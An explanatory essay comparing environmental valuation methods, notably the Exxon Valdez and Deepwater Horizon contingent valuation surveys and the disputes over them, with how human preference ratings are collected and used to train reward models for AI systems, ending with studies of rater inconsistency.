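# Lessons from Environmental Valuation for Eliciting and Representing Human Values in AI

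## How nature is valued and how AI systems are given values

Environmental valuation is the practice of working out what rivers, forests, species and landscapes are worth to people, so that governments, courts and companies can consider it when they decide what to build, protect or compensate. Economists took it up in earnest in the 1960s, and philosophers, ecologists and Indigenous peoples have argued with them about it ever since. AI alignment is a younger field that aims to make AI systems act reliably in accordance with human values. Its researchers also have to find out what people value, and then turn the answer into something a machine can learn from.

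### Three ways a river can matter

*Instrumental value* is the worth something has as a means to an end someone wants. A river has instrumental value to a family that nets its salmon for food. Means are replaceable, at least in principle. If a nearby shop sold equally good salmon for no more than the netting costs, the family could lose the river's fish without losing any instrumental value. Martín-López makes the same point in *Plural valuation of nature matters for environmental sustainability and justice* with the example of an apple tree, since a supermarket can provide the same service to a city shopper.

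A biologist upstream may think the salmon have a claim to go on spawning whether or not anyone eats them, enjoys them or knows they are there. Such a biologist sees *intrinsic value* in the salmon, which is the worth something has in itself, whatever its use or meaning to people. John Muir, the writer who founded the Sierra Club in 1892, answered a question about what rattlesnakes are good for by writing that they are "good for themselves". *The Environmental Turn in Natural Resource Economics* (Banzhaf, 2016) quotes the passage.

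Some of the people along the river may also regard it as kin. They owe it care, expect care from it, and would not be quite the same people without it. Another river of the same length with the same fish would not make up for its loss. This is *relational value*, the value found in a relationship with a place, a being or other people. The Whanganui iwi, a Māori people of New Zealand, express it in the words "I am the River and the river is me", which a 2017 statute repeats. *Why nature matters* (Himes, Muraca and colleagues, 2023) compares such ties to friendship, which loses its meaning once someone treats it as a means to something else.

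Himes and colleagues reviewed 239 papers for an intergovernmental assessment of nature's values. About three quarters referred to intrinsic value and two thirds to instrumental value, but only a third to relational value, a term that environmental researchers hardly used before 2016, though the idea is much older. In ordinary speech, people mix the three kinds. Martín-López describes an interview about the Otún watershed in Colombia in which one person said, in quick succession, that the watershed is indispensable to life on the planet, that its clean water gives people health and a good life, and that many families depend on it for their income.

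### Pricing what nobody sells

*Cost-benefit analysis* adds up everyone's gains and losses from a project in money and compares the totals. In the United States, it developed around dam projects. Electricity has a market price but an undammed canyon doesn't, so for decades analysts left the canyon's value out of their calculations.

At first, the economist John Krutilla also treated wilderness and its beauty as a consideration outside economics. In 1958 he and Otto Eckstein compared two plans for Hells Canyon on the Snake River, in the north-western United States: one huge federal dam, or three smaller private ones. They counted hydroelectric power, flood control and navigation but not the wilderness, and concluded that a hypothetical two-dam scheme would be more efficient than either plan.

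In "Conservation Reconsidered" (1967), Krutilla argued that economic analysis should count the value of wilderness. For many people, the continued existence of a natural wonder or a fragile ecosystem is "a significant part of the real income". Krutilla had in mind people such as Sierra Club members, who feel real distress at the loss of a species. Economists now use the term *existence value* for the value people place on a thing's existence, apart from any use they make of it. If people would give something up to keep a canyon wild, then damming it has a cost, and an analysis that omits that cost is wrong by its own standards. Krutilla added two reasons for leaning towards preservation. The first is that preserving a canyon keeps the option of damming it later, whereas damming it is irreversible. The second is that technology keeps finding substitutes for raw materials and sources of power,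 but it does not produce new canyons.

A test soon came on the Snake River, where utilities wanted to build another dam in Hells Canyon. In 1967 the Supreme Court told the federal regulator to consider whether any dam there was in the public interest, and Krutilla gave expert evidence. In *The Economics of Environmental Preservation*, Fisher, Krutilla and Cicchetti (1972) complained that a vast literature on water projects, going back to the 1930s, contained "virtually nothing" on their environmental costs. Banzhaf reports that, by their calculation, preserving the canyon had to be worth only $52,000 to $147,000 in the base year to be a better choice than the dam. The best estimates of its recreational value alone were several times that. The economic case for preservation therefore did not need a figure for existence value, the hardest part to measure.

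Existence value is easily mistaken for intrinsic value. Krutilla counted the loss to Muir's followers if the salmon disappeared, but not the salmon's own claim to exist. Himes and colleagues place the economists' existence value mostly under instrumental value because it records the satisfaction of a human preference, though they note that some writers use the phrase for a right to exist. In the 1940s, the ecologist Aldo Leopold had complained that when a species without economic value is in danger, "we invent subterfuges to give it economic importance". Krutilla in effect replied that no subterfuge is necessary, because people's love for the species already gives it economic value. This seems right as economics, but it doesn't address Leopold's other claim, that such creatures are entitled to go on existing.

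The usual measure of nature's value is *willingness to pay*, the most money a person would give up to gain or keep something. *The Sale of Solitude*, in the magazine *Resources*, contrasts this with the compensation people would need to feel as well off after losing a wild area as before. Its extreme example is someone with a bare subsistence income who can enjoy such an area for months each year. That person can offer very little money to keep the area but might need a great deal to make up for losing it. Martín-López reports that wealthy city-dwellers tend to give nature a higher monetary value than poorer rural people do, and part of that difference must come from their having more money.

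Researchers have three main ways to elicit values:

- **Observed behaviour.** Visitors to a river spend money and time to get there, and from the way visits fall off with distance an economist can estimate what a visit is worth to them. The idea is old. According to Martinez-Alier, Munda and O'Neill (1998), in *Weak comparability of values as a foundation for ecological economics*, the economist Ludwig von Mises conceded in 1920 that the accounts of a hydroelectric scheme would omit the beauty of the waterfall it spoiled, except where the loss showed up in tourist traffic.
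- **Surveys about payment.** Someone who never visits the river but would hate to lose it leaves no trail of spending, so economists who want a money figure for existence value have to ask. In *contingent valuation* they ask what people would pay for a described change in something that has no market price. In a *choice experiment* people choose between options that differ in several features and in price, and the researcher calculates the worth of each feature from the choices.
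- **Group discussion.** In *deliberative valuation* people state what matters to them during or after a structured conversation. Researchers who study relational values often use this method, along with interviews and storytelling, and they may come away without any number at all.

The dispute over money involves a philosophical distinction between incommensurable and incomparable goods. Two goods are *incommensurable* if they cannot be measured on a common scale. For example, a town may judge that its salmon run matters more than slightly cheaper electricity but have no unit for saying how much more. The two goods would be *incomparable* only if neither was better and they were not equally good, so that they had no overall ranking.

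Chang (2013), in *Incommensurability (and Incomparability)*, warns against inferring incomparability from incommensurability, since values that share no unit may still be ranked. Usage varies, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* applies "incommensurable" to options that are neither better, nor worse, nor equal. On Chang's account, if no single unit measures all values, cost-benefit analysis cannot be an accurate way of weighing goods. People can still choose sensibly, as Martinez-Alier and colleagues illustrate with a 1919 example from the philosopher Otto Neurath. Two factories make the same product in the same quantity, one with 200 workers and 100 tons of coal, the other with 300 workers and 40 tons. Which plan is better depends on what one expects of solar and water power and on how much one fears that later generations will freeze. People can debate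 this and reach a decision without first converting coal and labour into a common unit.

### From comparisons to a score

A language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, first learns to predict text, which makes it fluent but does not make it helpful or decent. The standard remedy is *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, which *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes in three stages. Developers first train the model on examples of good answers. Next, the model produces several answers to the same request, people say which they prefer, and a second model, the *reward model*, learns to predict those preferences. Finally, developers train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly, usually with a penalty for moving too far from its starting point.

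The middle stage is the one that resembles a valuation survey. Lambert, in *Lecture 8*, of a course on the method, shows two short poems by different AI models about an optimistic goldfish, and asks which is better. There is no correct answer to check against, only somebody's preference. To get from such choices to scores, developers use a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If the reward model gives answer A the score r(A) and answer B the score r(B), then the probability that a person prefers A is

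$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)} + e^{r(B)}}$$

where e is about 2.718. Suppose one goldfish poem scores 2 and the other scores 1. Then e² is about 7.39, e¹ is about 2.72, and 7.39 divided by their sum is 0.73, so about 73 people in 100 should prefer the first poem. Only the gap counts: scores of 12 and 11 give the same 73. Training runs the formula backwards. The developers have the choices and adjust the reward model until its scores make those choices as probable as possible. If three people in four preferred the first poem, the best-fitting gap would be about 1.1. The formula is still in everyday use. *Interaction-as-a-Judge* (2026), a study of how to judge websites that AI systems build, trains its reward model in this way.

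As a rule of thumb, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) suggests collecting four to eight answers to each of 50,000 to 100,000 requests and having three people judge every pair of answers, at $2 to $5 a comparison. It also tells developers to discard pairs on which fewer than 70% of the judges agree. With three judges, a two-to-one split is 67% agreement, so developers would keep only the pairs on which all three agree.

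Developers can also start from a list of principles written by people. The AI company Anthropic does this for its Claude models, using a method called *Constitutional AI*. As Interconnects, Lambert's newsletter, describes it, the model first criticises its own answers against the principles, checking for example whether they encourage violence or are true. It then rewrites the answers, and the developers train it on the new versions. Next, a model instead of a person compares pairs of answers using a randomly chosen principle, and its choices serve as preference data.

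AI-generated judgements have since spread well beyond that method. Lambert recalls in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that people were at first the only reliable source of feedback, an assumption that "rapidly broke down" as models improved. In *Lecture 7*, Lambert dates the change to the arrival of GPT-4-class models. Research supports much of this substitution. According to *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations* (2026), Lee and colleagues found that training on AI preferences does about as well as training on human ones, both for summaries and for helpful and harmless dialogue. *The Hitchhiker's Guide* puts an AI judge's agreement with people at 85 to 90%, for a tenth of the cost. The publisher Manning's outline of a chapter on the subject describes a common division of labour in which AI judges handle most cases and people handle the hard or sensitive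 ones. It describes human labels as noisy but with little systematic bias, and AI labels as less noisy but systematically biased. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (2026) defines that bias as any departure of the AI's preferences from the human ones, so human judgement remains the standard even where people supply few of the labels. It is hard to establish what share of the labels people still supply for the leading commercial models, because very few developers publish their preference data together with how they collected it.

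### Why compare the two

The two fields share some ancestry. Lambert traces the AI method back through economics to Jeremy Bentham's attempt to measure all of life on one scale, and Banzhaf finds Bentham's maxim behind early American conservation policy, which sought the greatest good of the greatest number "for the longest time". Lambert's history does not include environmental valuation, and the parallel with it rests on similar procedures. In both fields, specialists ask people a question, treat the answers as evidence of preference, compress them into a number and use it to guide what happens next. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues that this reliance on preferences dominates alignment theory and practice, and that the field has not absorbed the criticisms of it. Environmental economists have had to answer such criticisms for half a century, often before courts and regulators,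 where opponents had strong reasons to look for weaknesses.

Despite this likeness, a valuation survey measures what a thing is worth to people, whereas an AI comparison records which of two replies they prefer. Preferring one reply about a dam does not show how much a person values the river. Willingness to pay measures how much people care, although their wealth distorts it. A choice between two replies gives the rich no extra weight, but it does not record how strongly people feel, so a three-to-one majority produces the same gap in score whether the minority was indifferent or appalled.

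Valuation studies and reward models differ most in how their results are used. A valuation study informs one decision about one place. In the Hells Canyon case, the regulator knew which canyon, dam and fish were at stake, and could read the economists' figure and disregard it. A reward model's scores shape how a language model behaves in millions of situations that nobody foresaw when the raters compared responses, and no official reviews each score before it takes effect. If the scores are slightly wrong, training pushes the model towards the error.

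AI developers have an easier task in one respect, because their mistakes need not be permanent. Nobody can undo the flooding of a canyon, but *Deep Reinforcement Learning* points out that developers keep revising their preference data and reward models. Someone has to notice a mistake before developers can correct it, however, and secrecy makes that harder. Companies seldom show outsiders the instructions they give to raters, and Lambert describes the link between those instructions, the data and the finished model's behaviour as largely unaudited.

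## The Exxon Valdez survey and the dispute over what it measured

In the Hells Canyon case, recreation alone was worth more than the dam, so nobody needed a figure for existence value. The State of Alaska needed one two decades later, after the Exxon Valdez oil spill. Shortly after midnight on 24 March 1989, the tanker hit a reef in Prince William Sound and spilled about 11 million gallons of crude oil, which fouled more than 1,000 miles of shore. The Sound is remote, and *Contingent Valuation* (Carson, 2012) cites an estimate of only about $4 million for the recreation lost there. If the public lost much more than that, most of the loss fell on people who would never go there.

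A federal appeals court ruled the same year that governments could claim compensation for such losses, which American lawyers call passive-use values. It also found no justification for ranking contingent valuation below every other method of assessing damage. The method was still new, and Desvousges and colleagues (2010), in *Measuring nonuse damages using contingent valuation*, count only two nationally prominent surveys on water quality before the spill, neither about oil at sea.

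### How the survey worked

Alaska hired a team of economists and survey researchers under Richard Carson and Robert Mitchell, who spent 18 months on the questionnaire. They ran focus groups, trial interviews and four pilot surveys before the final version went out in January 1991. *Contingent Valuation and Lost Passive Use* (Carson, Mitchell and colleagues, 2003) explains that a survey firm drew about 1,600 homes at random across the United States and completed 1,043 interviews, a response rate of 75%. By chance, none of the homes was in Alaska. The original report, *A Contingent Valuation Study of Lost Passive Use Values* (Carson, Mitchell and colleagues, 1992), treats this as helpful because it leaves a nearly pure measure of how much the Sound mattered to people who did not use it. It also means that the figure reflects no answers from people living on the oiled shore, such as those in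 the Alaska Native villages.

Each interview lasted about 40 minutes, and interviewers spent almost half of that time on description. They showed maps and photographs of the Sound, but no pictures of oiled birds. They said that the oil had killed between 75,000 and 150,000 seabirds, that no species was in danger of extinction, and that scientists expected the bird populations to recover within three to five years. When theory and good survey practice allowed two options, the team chose the one more likely to produce a lower value.

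Interviewers then told respondents that another spill like this one would almost certainly happen within ten years unless a prevention plan was adopted. Under the plan, two Coast Guard ships would escort each tanker through the Sound and contain the oil if there was an accident. The oil companies would pay a special tax towards the cost, and every household would pay a one-time tax. The interviewer went through some respectable reasons for voting no, such as not being able to afford it, and then asked whether the respondent would vote for the plan at a stated price. Each household had been randomly assigned one of four prices.

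| One-off tax | For | Against | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | 67% | 30% | 3% |
| $30 | 52% | 39% | 9% |
| $60 | 51% | 44% | 6% |
| $120 | 34% | 59% | 7% |

Interviewers then asked everyone about a second price, which was higher if the first answer was yes and lower if it was no. From the two answers the team estimated what share of households would pay any given amount, counting "not sure" as no. The original report estimated that half of households would pay at least about $31 ($30 in the 2003 article). Multiplying $31 by the 90.8 million English-speaking U.S. households gives $2.8 billion.

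That multiplication used the median, which is the price at which the vote would tie. A total should be calculated from the mean, which depends heavily on what one assumes about the few people who would pay a great deal. If each household is credited only with the lowest amount consistent with its answers, the mean is $54 and the total is $4.9 billion. A fitted curve that allows for people who would pay nothing gives a mean of $79 and a total of $7.2 billion. The team presented $2.8 billion as a lower bound, and it was one for the total implied by these answers.

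Answers to the second question depended on the price people had heard in the first. When $60 was the first price, 51% voted for the plan, but only 26% of those who had first heard $30 went on to accept $60. Carson and colleagues expected something like this, since people who hear one price and then a higher one may suspect the government of wasting the difference. This explanation is sensible, and the effect lowers the estimate, but hearing $30 first still halved support for the same plan at the same price. Two years later, however, another organisation put the questionnaire to a new national sample and obtained almost identical values.

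### What Exxon paid, and to whom

In 1991 Exxon settled with the state and federal governments for $1 billion in natural resource damages and restitution. It had also spent more than $2 billion on responding to the spill and restoring the area. A footnote in Carson shows that his "settlement" of about $3 billion is the sum of these two amounts, though the wording makes it look as though Exxon paid the survey's figure. The state had shared the survey's results with Exxon, but how much they affected the bargaining is unknown, and no court ruled on them.

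Popular accounts often confuse this settlement with a private lawsuit. In 1994 an Anchorage jury awarded fishermen and other private plaintiffs $287 million for their actual losses and $5 billion in punitive damages. The Supreme Court cut the punitive damages to about $508 million in 2008. The survey played no part in that award, and its designers had deliberately left out private losses such as commercial fishing.

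The Coast Guard later adopted an escort scheme much like the one in the questionnaire. Soon afterwards, a tanker leaving Valdez had steering trouble, and its escort pushed it away when it was about 100 feet from the rocks.

### Birds, lakes and moral satisfaction

Exxon had meanwhile sponsored its own research on contingent valuation and presented it at a conference in 1992. The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), the US agency responsible for writing the new rules on oil spill damages, appointed six experts to judge the method. The Nobel laureate economists Kenneth Arrow and Robert Solow chaired the panel. Solow and another member, the survey researcher Howard Schuman, had earlier advised the Alaska team but were not responsible for its decisions. The panel took the evidence against such surveys seriously in its *Report of the NOAA Panel on Contingent Valuation* (Arrow,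 Solow and colleagues, 1993).

It found one result from the Exxon conference "very striking". Desvousges and colleagues had asked shoppers what they would pay to stop migratory birds from dying in oil-filled ponds. One group was told that the measure would save 2,000 birds, another 20,000 and a third 200,000. The average answers were $80, $78 and $88, so saving a hundred times as many birds raised the average by a tenth.

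However, the questionnaire was flawed because it also told people what share of all the birds was at stake, and the three shares were "much less than 1%", "less than 1%" and "about 2%". Carson remarks that a professional ecologist might well have given the same answer to all three. When Michael Hanemann, one of the Alaska economists, repeated the study in a shopping mall with shares of 1% and 10%, people offered clearly more for the larger share. This makes the bird study much weaker evidence. It also suggests that the shoppers had put a price on the health of the population, which is reasonable to care about but was not what the researchers were varying.

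The psychologist Daniel Kahneman had found something similar in the 1980s, when people offered only slightly more to clean up all the lakes in Ontario than the lakes of one region. In 1992 he and the economist Jack Knetsch published a telephone experiment carried out in the Vancouver area. One group said what they would pay for better environmental services in general, then how much of that should go to preparing for disasters, and then how much of that should go to rescue equipment and trained staff. Another group was asked only about the equipment and staff. The median answer for the whole range of services was $50. For equipment and staff, it was $25 in the group asked only about them and $1 in the group that had started with the whole range. Three items valued separately at $25 each could therefore total more than the whole range that includes them. Kahneman and Knetsch called this effect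 *embedding*.

They also asked other people how much moral satisfaction they would get from contributing to various causes, and these ratings predicted fairly well which causes would attract larger sums. Their explanation was that people who name a price for seabirds may be paying for the feeling of having done something good, and would pay about as much for another good deed of that kind. The panel called this the "warm glow" and thought it "potentially a very damaging criticism". If it is right, the survey measures a real satisfaction rather than the value of the birds, and it would be odd to charge Exxon for that.

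Carson and colleagues replied that most of these experiments described the goods in far too little detail, unlike the Alaska interview. In another of their surveys, people offered less than $1 on average for clearer air over the Grand Canyon on ten bad days a year, so respondents do not offer the same sum for every good cause. Carson adds that economic theory predicts lower values for goods that come later in a list, because the respondent has hypothetically already spent some money and acquired some substitutes. That would explain some decline, but it is less convincing for a fall from $25 to $1 among people who had committed only $50.

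The Alaska survey could not settle whether its own figure depended on the amount of damage, because every respondent heard about the same spill. Its designers could show only that people who expected worse damage from another spill were willing to pay more. They called this suggestive, which seems about right, since people who care more about Prince William Sound may also be more likely to expect severe damage.

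### Accepting and paying

Because the public already owned Prince William Sound, on the standard economic view Exxon owed people the amount they would have accepted to put up with the spill. The Alaska team and the NOAA panel both said that this amount, called *willingness to accept*, was the correct measure, but both preferred to ask what people would pay. Respondents find it hard to believe an offer to buy their share of a public place, and the panel feared that they would name unrealistic sums.

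Horowitz and McConnell reviewed 45 studies in 2002 and found that people demanded on average about seven times as much to give something up as they would pay to get it, with the widest gaps for goods that are not sold in shops. Hanemann had shown in 1991 that ordinary economic theory allows a very large gap when money cannot buy anything similar, and Carson points out that the gap is about as large in experiments with real transactions as it is in surveys. The gap is therefore poor evidence against surveys in particular, although critics take it as a sign that the answers are unreliable. It does mean that the valuation depends on a prior decision about who owns the coast. For practical reasons, the Alaska team asked people whether they would pay to protect something that was already theirs.

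### Promised and real money

The panel was also worried that people answering a survey don't have to pay what they say they would. It knew of only a few experiments that compared stated payments with real ones. In Norway, Seip and Strand asked people what they would pay to join an environmental organisation, then gave some of them the chance to join. Actual payments fell well short of what people had said. In Montana, Duffield and Patterson asked one group whether they would give money to keep water flowing in two rivers where rare fish spawn, and asked another group to donate for the same purpose. More people in the first group promised money than people in the second group gave it, but those who gave donated about as much as the others had promised.

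Economists call this overstatement *hypothetical bias*. A later review of laboratory studies, which Carson cites, found a median ratio of hypothetical to real payments of 1.35, with a few enormous outliers. If the Alaska answers were inflated by that much, the $2.8 billion would fall to about $2.1 billion. That is a large correction, but there would still be a case for compensation.

Carson doubts that even this correction is needed. In the laboratory, experimenters repeatedly tell students that their answers have no effect, whereas a survey respondent who thinks that the government may act on the results, and can make everyone pay, has a reason to answer truthfully. Carson and colleagues also collected 616 comparisons, from 83 studies, between survey values and values inferred from behaviour such as travel to fishing sites. The survey values were 11% lower on average. This is good evidence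 for places that people use, but weak evidence for existence value, which made up nearly all of the Alaska estimate. Ballots on conservation measures are a closer test, because people who will never visit a place can still vote on it. Carson, citing *From Exxon to BP* (Kling, Phaneuf and Zhao, 2012), reports that surveys have predicted such votes well, but there have been few opportunities to check.

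### What the NOAA panel required

The panel decided that a careful survey could be "the starting point of a judicial process of damage assessment", but it set strict standards. Interviewers should question a random sample, preferably face to face, and remind people of similar places that were unharmed and of other things they could do with the money. They should ask why people voted as they did, and allow them not to vote. Designers should test the effect of photographs in advance, and the panel faulted the Alaska team for neglecting this. When in doubt, designers should choose the option that gave the lower value.

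The panel preferred a *referendum format*, a yes-or-no vote at a stated tax, partly because it was more realistic. Americans occasionally vote on local spending, but hardly anyone has to name the largest sum they would pay for a clean coast, and trivial details of the question can sway people's answers when the task is so unfamiliar. An open question also lets respondents make a point by naming a huge sum without having to pay it. A vote removes that temptation, because someone who values the plan at $50 does best to vote yes at $30 and no at $60, whatever they feel about oil companies. The panel admitted that some people would vote no for other reasons, such as thinking the polluter should pay (a *protest response*).

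The panel based the scope test on consistency within the answers, because nobody can check a stated existence value against the true one. If people want something, they should normally be willing to pay somewhat more for more of it. The panel would therefore call a survey unreliable if it showed "inadequate responsiveness to the scope of the environmental insult", and it put the burden of proof on the survey's designers. Separate groups had to value the smaller and the larger damage, because a person asked about both would see what was expected and adjust the second answer to fit. *Was the NOAA Panel Correct About Contingent Valuation?*, a working paper from the research institute Resources for the Future, records that this demonstration became known as a scope test. The argument has continued ever since because the panel did not say how much more people had to offer.

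Researchers soon tested the recommendations. In *Referendum Design and Contingent Valuation*, Carson, Hanemann and colleagues (1995) added a "would not vote" option to the Alaska questionnaire. When they counted the people who chose it as voting against, neither the split of the vote nor the estimated value changed. By 1997 Carson had found 30 tests in which people were willing to pay more for a larger good, so insensitivity to scope is evidently not inherent in the method. In two large face-to-face surveys, one about DDT on the seabed off Los Angeles and the other about Australia's Kakadu Conservation Zone, respondents valued the larger good at almost twice as much as the smaller one.

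### Diamond and Hausman against Hanemann and Carson

The economists Peter Diamond and Jerry Hausman thought this test much too easy. A value can rise with the size of the good and still rise by far too little. In Diamond and Hausman (1994), *Contingent Valuation*, they called for an *adding-up test*. Suppose that A and B are two stretches of coast. Then

$$W(A \text{ and } B) = W(A) + W(B \text{ once people have } A \text{ and have paid for it})$$

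where W is willingness to pay. If one group would pay $30 for A, and a second group, told that it has already paid $30 for A, would pay another $20 for B, then a third group should offer about $50 for both. If the third group offers $32, the answers cannot all be measures of the same underlying values. Diamond and Hausman knew of no survey that had passed, and concluded that the method was unfit for damage claims and for cost-benefit analysis alike.

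Hanemann defended it in the same issue of the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*. He argued that wording affects the results of all surveys, including those that supply economists with their figures on income and employment, and that the remedy is to write better questions. He was also untroubled by the charge that people make up their values during the interview, because people work out their view of many things only when they have to, in shops as well as in surveys. He cared about whether the view they arrive at is stable.

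The journal returned to the subject in 2012, after the Deepwater Horizon spill. *Contingent Valuation: From Dubious to Hopeless* (Hausman, 2012) found that hypothetical bias, embedding, and the gap between willingness to pay and willingness to accept all remained after two decades and millions of dollars of research. Until that changed, Hausman wrote, such surveys should have "zero weight" in public decisions. Hausman argued that courts could rely on experts to estimate the cost of restoring the damaged environment, and that legislatures could decide the rest, as they already do.

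Carson answered that the alternative to an imperfect figure is usually zero, which is never right for something the public cares about. Paying for restoration does not avoid the question of value either. If a company destroyed the wetlands of San Francisco Bay and offered restored prairie in Nebraska, nobody could say how much prairie was enough without knowing what people thought the wetlands were worth. Carson also notes that students have failed the adding-up test with coffee and pizza. This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks that market behaviour is perfectly consistent, but it is less reassuring to a judge who has to set damages. Both sides had an interest in the outcome. Exxon had paid for much of the critical research, and Carson has worked for governments on damage claims since the Exxon Valdez.

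### The Deepwater Horizon survey

In April 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig, which was working for BP, started a much larger spill in the Gulf of Mexico. The US government commissioned a new survey from a team that included Carson, Hanemann and others from the Alaska study. The team followed the NOAA guidelines and could draw on twenty years of criticism. After about three years of development, the survey went to a national sample, first through interviewers and then by mail. It described a programme that would prevent the damage from another such spill and asked respondents to vote for or against it at a stated one-off tax. Bishop and colleagues published the results in *Science* in 2017.

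This time the designers included a scope test. Some people read about oiled marshes, dead birds and lost recreation, while others also read about harm to dolphins, deep-water corals, young fish and young sea turtles. The average household would pay $136 to prevent the shorter list of injuries and $153 to prevent the longer one. Multiplying $153 by the number of households gives the published total of $17.2 billion.

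The $17 difference was statistically significant, so the survey passed the test in its usual form, but that does not show whether $17 is enough for the dolphins, corals and turtles. Somebody already paying $136 to protect the Gulf may reasonably add only a little for further species. The same pattern would appear if people were paying for a warm glow, the satisfaction of giving, and that satisfaction rose slightly as the list got longer. A comparison of two packages cannot distinguish these explanations. The compensation did not depend on this figure. BP had settled in 2016, with up to $8.8 billion for natural resources, and the government had based its assessment on what restoration required.

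Experts still disagree about the method, but governments continue to use it. Carson counts thousands of studies in more than 130 countries, and the US Environmental Protection Agency relied on it to estimate the benefits of the Clean Water Act. Johnston and colleagues issued 23 new recommendations for such surveys in 2017, which suggests that the field thinks good practice can be distinguished from bad. *From Hopeless to Curious?* (2013), a reply to Hausman, argues only that the debate is still open and that dismissal is unwarranted. That seems to be the common position among people who work with these surveys when the goods are familiar and well described. Existence value for remote places remains much more contested, and Hausman's side has not changed its position.

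### Whether there was a value to find

Better survey design reduced several of the early faults. Detailed descriptions and realistic taxes made respondents less likely to answer a different question from the one asked. Having respondents vote on a proposal, instead of naming the amount they would pay, removed the easiest way to exaggerate. Many surveys now pass scope tests that the early ones failed.

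The remaining disagreement is about what was in people's minds before the interviewer arrived. Hausman believes respondents are often "inventing their answers on the fly". Hanemann could accept much of this, provided the invented answers are stable. Psychologists use the term *constructed preference* for a preference that a person forms while answering and that therefore depends on how the question is asked. Few people in Ohio probably had a price in mind for Alaskan murres, the seabirds that made up most of the dead, before someone showed them a photograph of one. The same doubt applies to people who compare two AI replies on a subject they have never considered.

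The Alaska results fit this description fairly well. The same questionnaire gave almost the same median two years apart, so people were not answering at random. But support for a $60 tax depended on whether the interviewer had mentioned $30 first. Repeating a questionnaire can show that people respond to it consistently, but not that another equally careful and fair questionnaire would also have given a median near $31.

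## Whether the ratings that train AI systems measure preferences

AI developers seldom ask a rater the same question twice, so they rarely learn whether the rater would give the same answer. Economists have tested survey answers for this kind of inconsistency and other weaknesses for decades, and *AI-megeddon*, a short University of Stirling post on survey design, applies their work to AI. According to the post, research after the Exxon Valdez survey showed that people's answers shift with superficial changes to a question and shift too little when its substance changes. Anyone who collects human feedback on AI should be prepared for both problems.

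In *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) looked for such problems in two published collections of ratings. They argue that AI researchers have spent years improving how they combine ratings but have made almost no effort to check whether the ratings express preferences.

### From no opinion to a settled preference

In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse reported that on several political issues, people's answers to the same question at different times were only weakly related. Many respondents apparently had no opinion and answered anyway, perhaps to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. Researchers call such an answer a *non-attitude*.

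Ghafouri and colleagues describe a spectrum from non-attitudes to genuine preferences, which hold steady over time and across different wordings and help predict what a person will do. Constructed preferences lie in between. They carry some information because the person is weighing real considerations, but which consideration comes to mind depends on the moment. For example, one person scored an AI's neutral reply to "Do you think Kanye is a good role model?" at 87 out of 100 on one occasion and 54 on another. The reply could be read as balanced or evasive. Some ratings are mistakes. Another person rated a reply that only repeated the user's words 47 one time and 1 another, and had probably not read it properly when giving the 47.

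Nobody can look up a person's true preference, so Ghafouri and colleagues propose judging answers by their consistency. Researchers can repeat a question later, reword it, swap the order of the two responses, or compare answers to different questions about the same value. For routine work, they suggest repeating 5 to 8% of each rater's items, which would add 5 to 10% to the cost.

### Raters who read "helpful" differently

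Consistency checks don't detect when raters understand a question differently from one another. One rater may take "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive, and a third practical enough to act on, and each can apply their own reading consistently for months. Their disagreement looks like a difference in values, so a developer might build a separate model for each group when clearer instructions would be the better remedy. To find such cases, researchers have to interview raters about how they understood the question or test statistically whether groups treat the same item differently. The shoppers in the bird study may likewise have answered a different question from the one the researchers meant.

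Even raters who agree on what the rating criteria mean have to decide which ones matter most. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who feels tired and can't concentrate. A good reply should be accurate, send the user to a doctor if necessary, and avoid frightening them. Which reply a rater picks depends on how they rank these aims, but the ranking isn't recorded. Buyl and colleagues found that raters in two safety datasets had a lot of latitude and often used it arbitrarily.

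Instructions can reduce this latitude. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues had people compare short routes taken by a vehicle in a simple game. They taught some participants to favour the route that collected more points and others the route that showed better decisions. Participants' choices moved close to the standard they had learned, but the training failed in a follow-up where they had to apply the standard to a new game. Changing only the wording of the question worked in some settings. Such instructions make the answers easier to interpret, but the designers have then decided in advance what "better" means.

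### Repeated and reworded questions

PRISM, the first dataset that Ghafouri and colleagues examined, records conversations in which people scored AI replies on a 100-point scale. By chance, some participants scored two or more near-identical exchanges. In 136 of the 683 pairs of such exchanges (20%), the two scores differed by at least 15 points. In 44 of those 136 pairs, the prompt, the reply and the AI model were exactly the same. Ghafouri and colleagues classified 25 of the 44 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as mistakes and 1 as a genuine but unsettled view. One participant scored the same reply to "Hello", "Hi there! How can I help you today?", at 10, 50 and 100.

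Those scores probably don't reflect any view about greetings, but they seem to do little harm. All 18 inconsistencies over greetings and other pleasantries were classed as non-attitudes, while none of the 4 on moral or political content were. Because all 44 cases were inconsistent to begin with, they don't show how common non-attitudes are in PRISM as a whole.

Ghafouri and colleagues also report that the typical PRISM participant gave conflicting scores on 56% of similar pairs. This figure seems to come from a much larger set of pairs that match only in the prompt. PRISM participants often scored several models' replies to one prompt, so some of these conflicts may be different scores for different replies, which would not be inconsistent.

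The second dataset is better suited to the purpose. For *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) had 100 people rate the same 150 requests to an AI system on a scale from 0 (harmless) to 100 (extremely harmful). Ghafouri and colleagues found seven pairs of similar requests among the 150 and treated three of those pairs as equivalent.

| Subject of the requests | How the two differed | Average harm ratings |
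|---|---|---|
| Degrees held by Goldman Sachs executives | Treated as equivalent | 6.2 and 6.2 |
| Finding weaknesses in an app | Treated as equivalent | 48.2 and 49.3 |
| Overriding a reactor's safety systems | Treated as equivalent | 79.6 and 64.7 |
| Winning children's trust online | Under 12, or aged 14 to 16 | 85.9 and 79.5 |
| A story about cruelty to a cat | Milder, or more graphic | 68.2 and 74.2 |
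| Objects used for self-injury | With or without a stated wish to avoid the risks | 63.1 and 68.4 |
| Student records at a named school | Grades only, or personal details | 28.4 and 51.1 |

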